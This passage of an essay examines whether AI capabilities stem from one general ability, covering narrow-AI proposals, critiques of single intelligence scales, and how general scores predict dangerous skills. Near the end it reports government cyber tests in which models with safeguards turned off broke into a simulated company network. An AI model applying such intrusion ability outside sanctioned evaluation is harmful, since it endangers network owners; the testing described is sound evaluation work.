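If mathematics and research judgement were separate abilities, models should rank differently on the two. *TASTE* is too small to show whether they do, and the relation between *TasteVal* and Epoch AI's capability index is only weak evidence. Efficiency at designing experiments doubled with every 15.7 points on the index until December 2025, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. If a single ability determined both efficiency and index scores, we might expect a steadier relation. But a point on the index may not represent the same amount of ability at every level, so the change could be an effect of the scale. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, showed no significant acceleration.

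Some unevenness comes from the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes from one step to the next, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model lacked an ability.

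These explanations are hard to tell apart because developers can train models most cheaply where software can check the answers, and that training may build separate skills. A better test would be to train a model heavily on research judgement and see whether its performance in mathematics or programming changed.

### Building narrow systems on purpose

Some researchers want developers to rely on narrow systems, partly because they fear sudden, broad gains in capability. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI could reach superhuman levels across the economy as a large collection of services. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and some would design and train new services on request. The collection would be general even though no single service pursued broad goals. This resembles AlphaZero's training method, which could produce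 a player for each new game.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He wants governments to prevent that combination and encourage "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. AlphaFold would qualify, since it is neither general nor autonomous. He also proposes capping training compute at 10²⁷ operations, over a thousand times the amount used to train Llama 2.

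The developer-effort explanation is the most favourable to these plans. If every ability needs its own investment, a system stays narrow unless someone pays to broaden it. The main obstacle to the plans is then that customers want one system for everything.

On the single-cause account, systems like AlphaFold are still feasible because they learn from their own specialised data. A superhuman medical researcher built from a language model would be harder to keep narrow. If its success depended on high general ability, it would have that ability in other fields too, and developers could limit it only by withholding knowledge or training it to refuse. Filtering a dangerous subject out of the training data removes facts, but the model could still reason about them if someone supplied them later.

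Under sampling theory, whether a system can be superhuman in only one field depends on the field. Predicting protein shapes may share few processes with other work, but running a long research project requires planning, reading and keeping track of a goal, which many other tasks also require. Under process overlap theory, an agent that could run such projects in chemistry would already have strong executive processes. By the simplified formula, raising its specialist strength in a new field from −2 to 2 would then raise its score there from about 10% to 78%, so a narrow agent might be easy to extend to other fields.

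Mutualism implies that a narrow system is at a disadvantage even in its own field. In the earlier example with five abilities and links of 0.158, abilities that develop together each reach 2.7 times their own limit, while an ability that develops alone stops at its limit. A specialist would therefore need a limit 2.7 times as high to match a general system. A developer might avoid this disadvantage by training a general system first and using it to teach a narrow one, but someone would then have to guard the general system.

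In some experiments, models trained narrowly also improved at neighbouring subjects, which suggests that the gains can spread a little, but not everywhere. The plans look most realistic for scientific problems with clear answers and plenty of data, and weaker for open-ended research, which advocates of general systems most want to automate. Patel and Han found that better training text keeps lowering the compute needed for the same results, so Aguirre's cap would also need regular tightening.

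A collection of narrow services could raise some of the same concerns as a general system. If a user or another AI system can call on a strong service in every field, the combination has broad ability. Drexler's plan depends on people controlling how the services work together.

### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale

These proposals separate generality from strength in one field. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further and reject the idea of ranking all intelligent systems on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and there is no correct way to divide them into types or weight them. Equally reasonable scoring schemes might therefore give the same system very different scores.

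They expect AI systems to have "strange intelligence", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. A bizarre mistake would then be weak evidence against broad ability, just as optical illusions are weak evidence that people are unintelligent. A high IQ test score would also not show that an AI system had the wider abilities that such a score may indicate in a person.

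The argument depends partly on how strongly abilities correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that a single scale sacrifices a lot of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". The correlations are strong among language models. Suppose two people each build an intelligence scale by adding up standardized scores on six tests, with no test in common, and every pair of the twelve tests correlates at 0.73. Each total has a variance of 6 + 30 × 0.73 = 27.9, and the two totals have a covariance of 36 × 0.73 = 26.3. The scales therefore correlate at 26.3/27.9, or 0.94, and would rank the models almost identically. If the tests correlated at only 0.10, the two scales would correlate at 0.40, and the choice between them would matter as much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say.

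This reply works for language models on the usual benchmarks, but it doesn't help anyone compare a language model with AlphaFold, an octopus or a self-driving car, and the philosophers are concerned with this wider range of minds. A single scale can therefore be useful for some populations of systems and arbitrary for others. Even among language models, the benchmarks are mostly text, and few test the vision and manual dexterity that Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider part of intelligence.

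### From general scores to particular dangers

A regulator could reasonably treat a model's high general score as a reason to test it for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. The score can't replace the test, even if the two are strongly correlated. Suppose the dangerous ability has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor. For a model two standard deviations above average on that factor, the best guess is that it is 1.6 standard deviations above average on the dangerous ability, but the 95% range is wide, from 0.4 to 2.8.

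This estimate is the same under all three accounts, as long as the new model resembles those that produced the correlation. The accounts disagree about models that developers have trained in an unusual way:

| Account | When a general score could mislead |
|---|---|
| Single cause | The developer has trained or suppressed the specific part of the dangerous skill |
| Sampling | The new training changed processes that the dangerous skill uses much more, or much less, than the benchmarks do |
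| Mutualism | Training continues after the test, so the dangerous skill is still catching up |
| Developer effort | The developer has changed how much it invests in the dangerous field |

General scores are most informative about the dangerous skill under the single-cause account, because raising general ability also raises that skill unless something offsets it. They are least informative under the developer-effort account, because if one company decides to invest in hacking skills, its model's general scores could stop predicting how well it hacks.

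Evaluators test for particular dangers directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate assessments of biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, and Mowshowitz discusses them alongside a general capability index in his review of the card.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of whether models with their cyber safeguards turned off could break into it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12.

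In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. This doesn't establish that hacking and biological skills rise separately, because the jump in hacking came between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio's finding concerns the later GPT-6.2 Astra. A break-in also requires many steps in a row, so a modest gain in reliability at each step could explain the jump in hacking. Even if one ability explained all these results, we could not tell from a general score how much of it a model needs to break into a particular network.

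General scores don't show whether a specialized system is dangerous. A program that designed dangerous proteins could score zero on law, mathematics and programming, so regulators would have to identify it by its purpose, its training data or a direct test.
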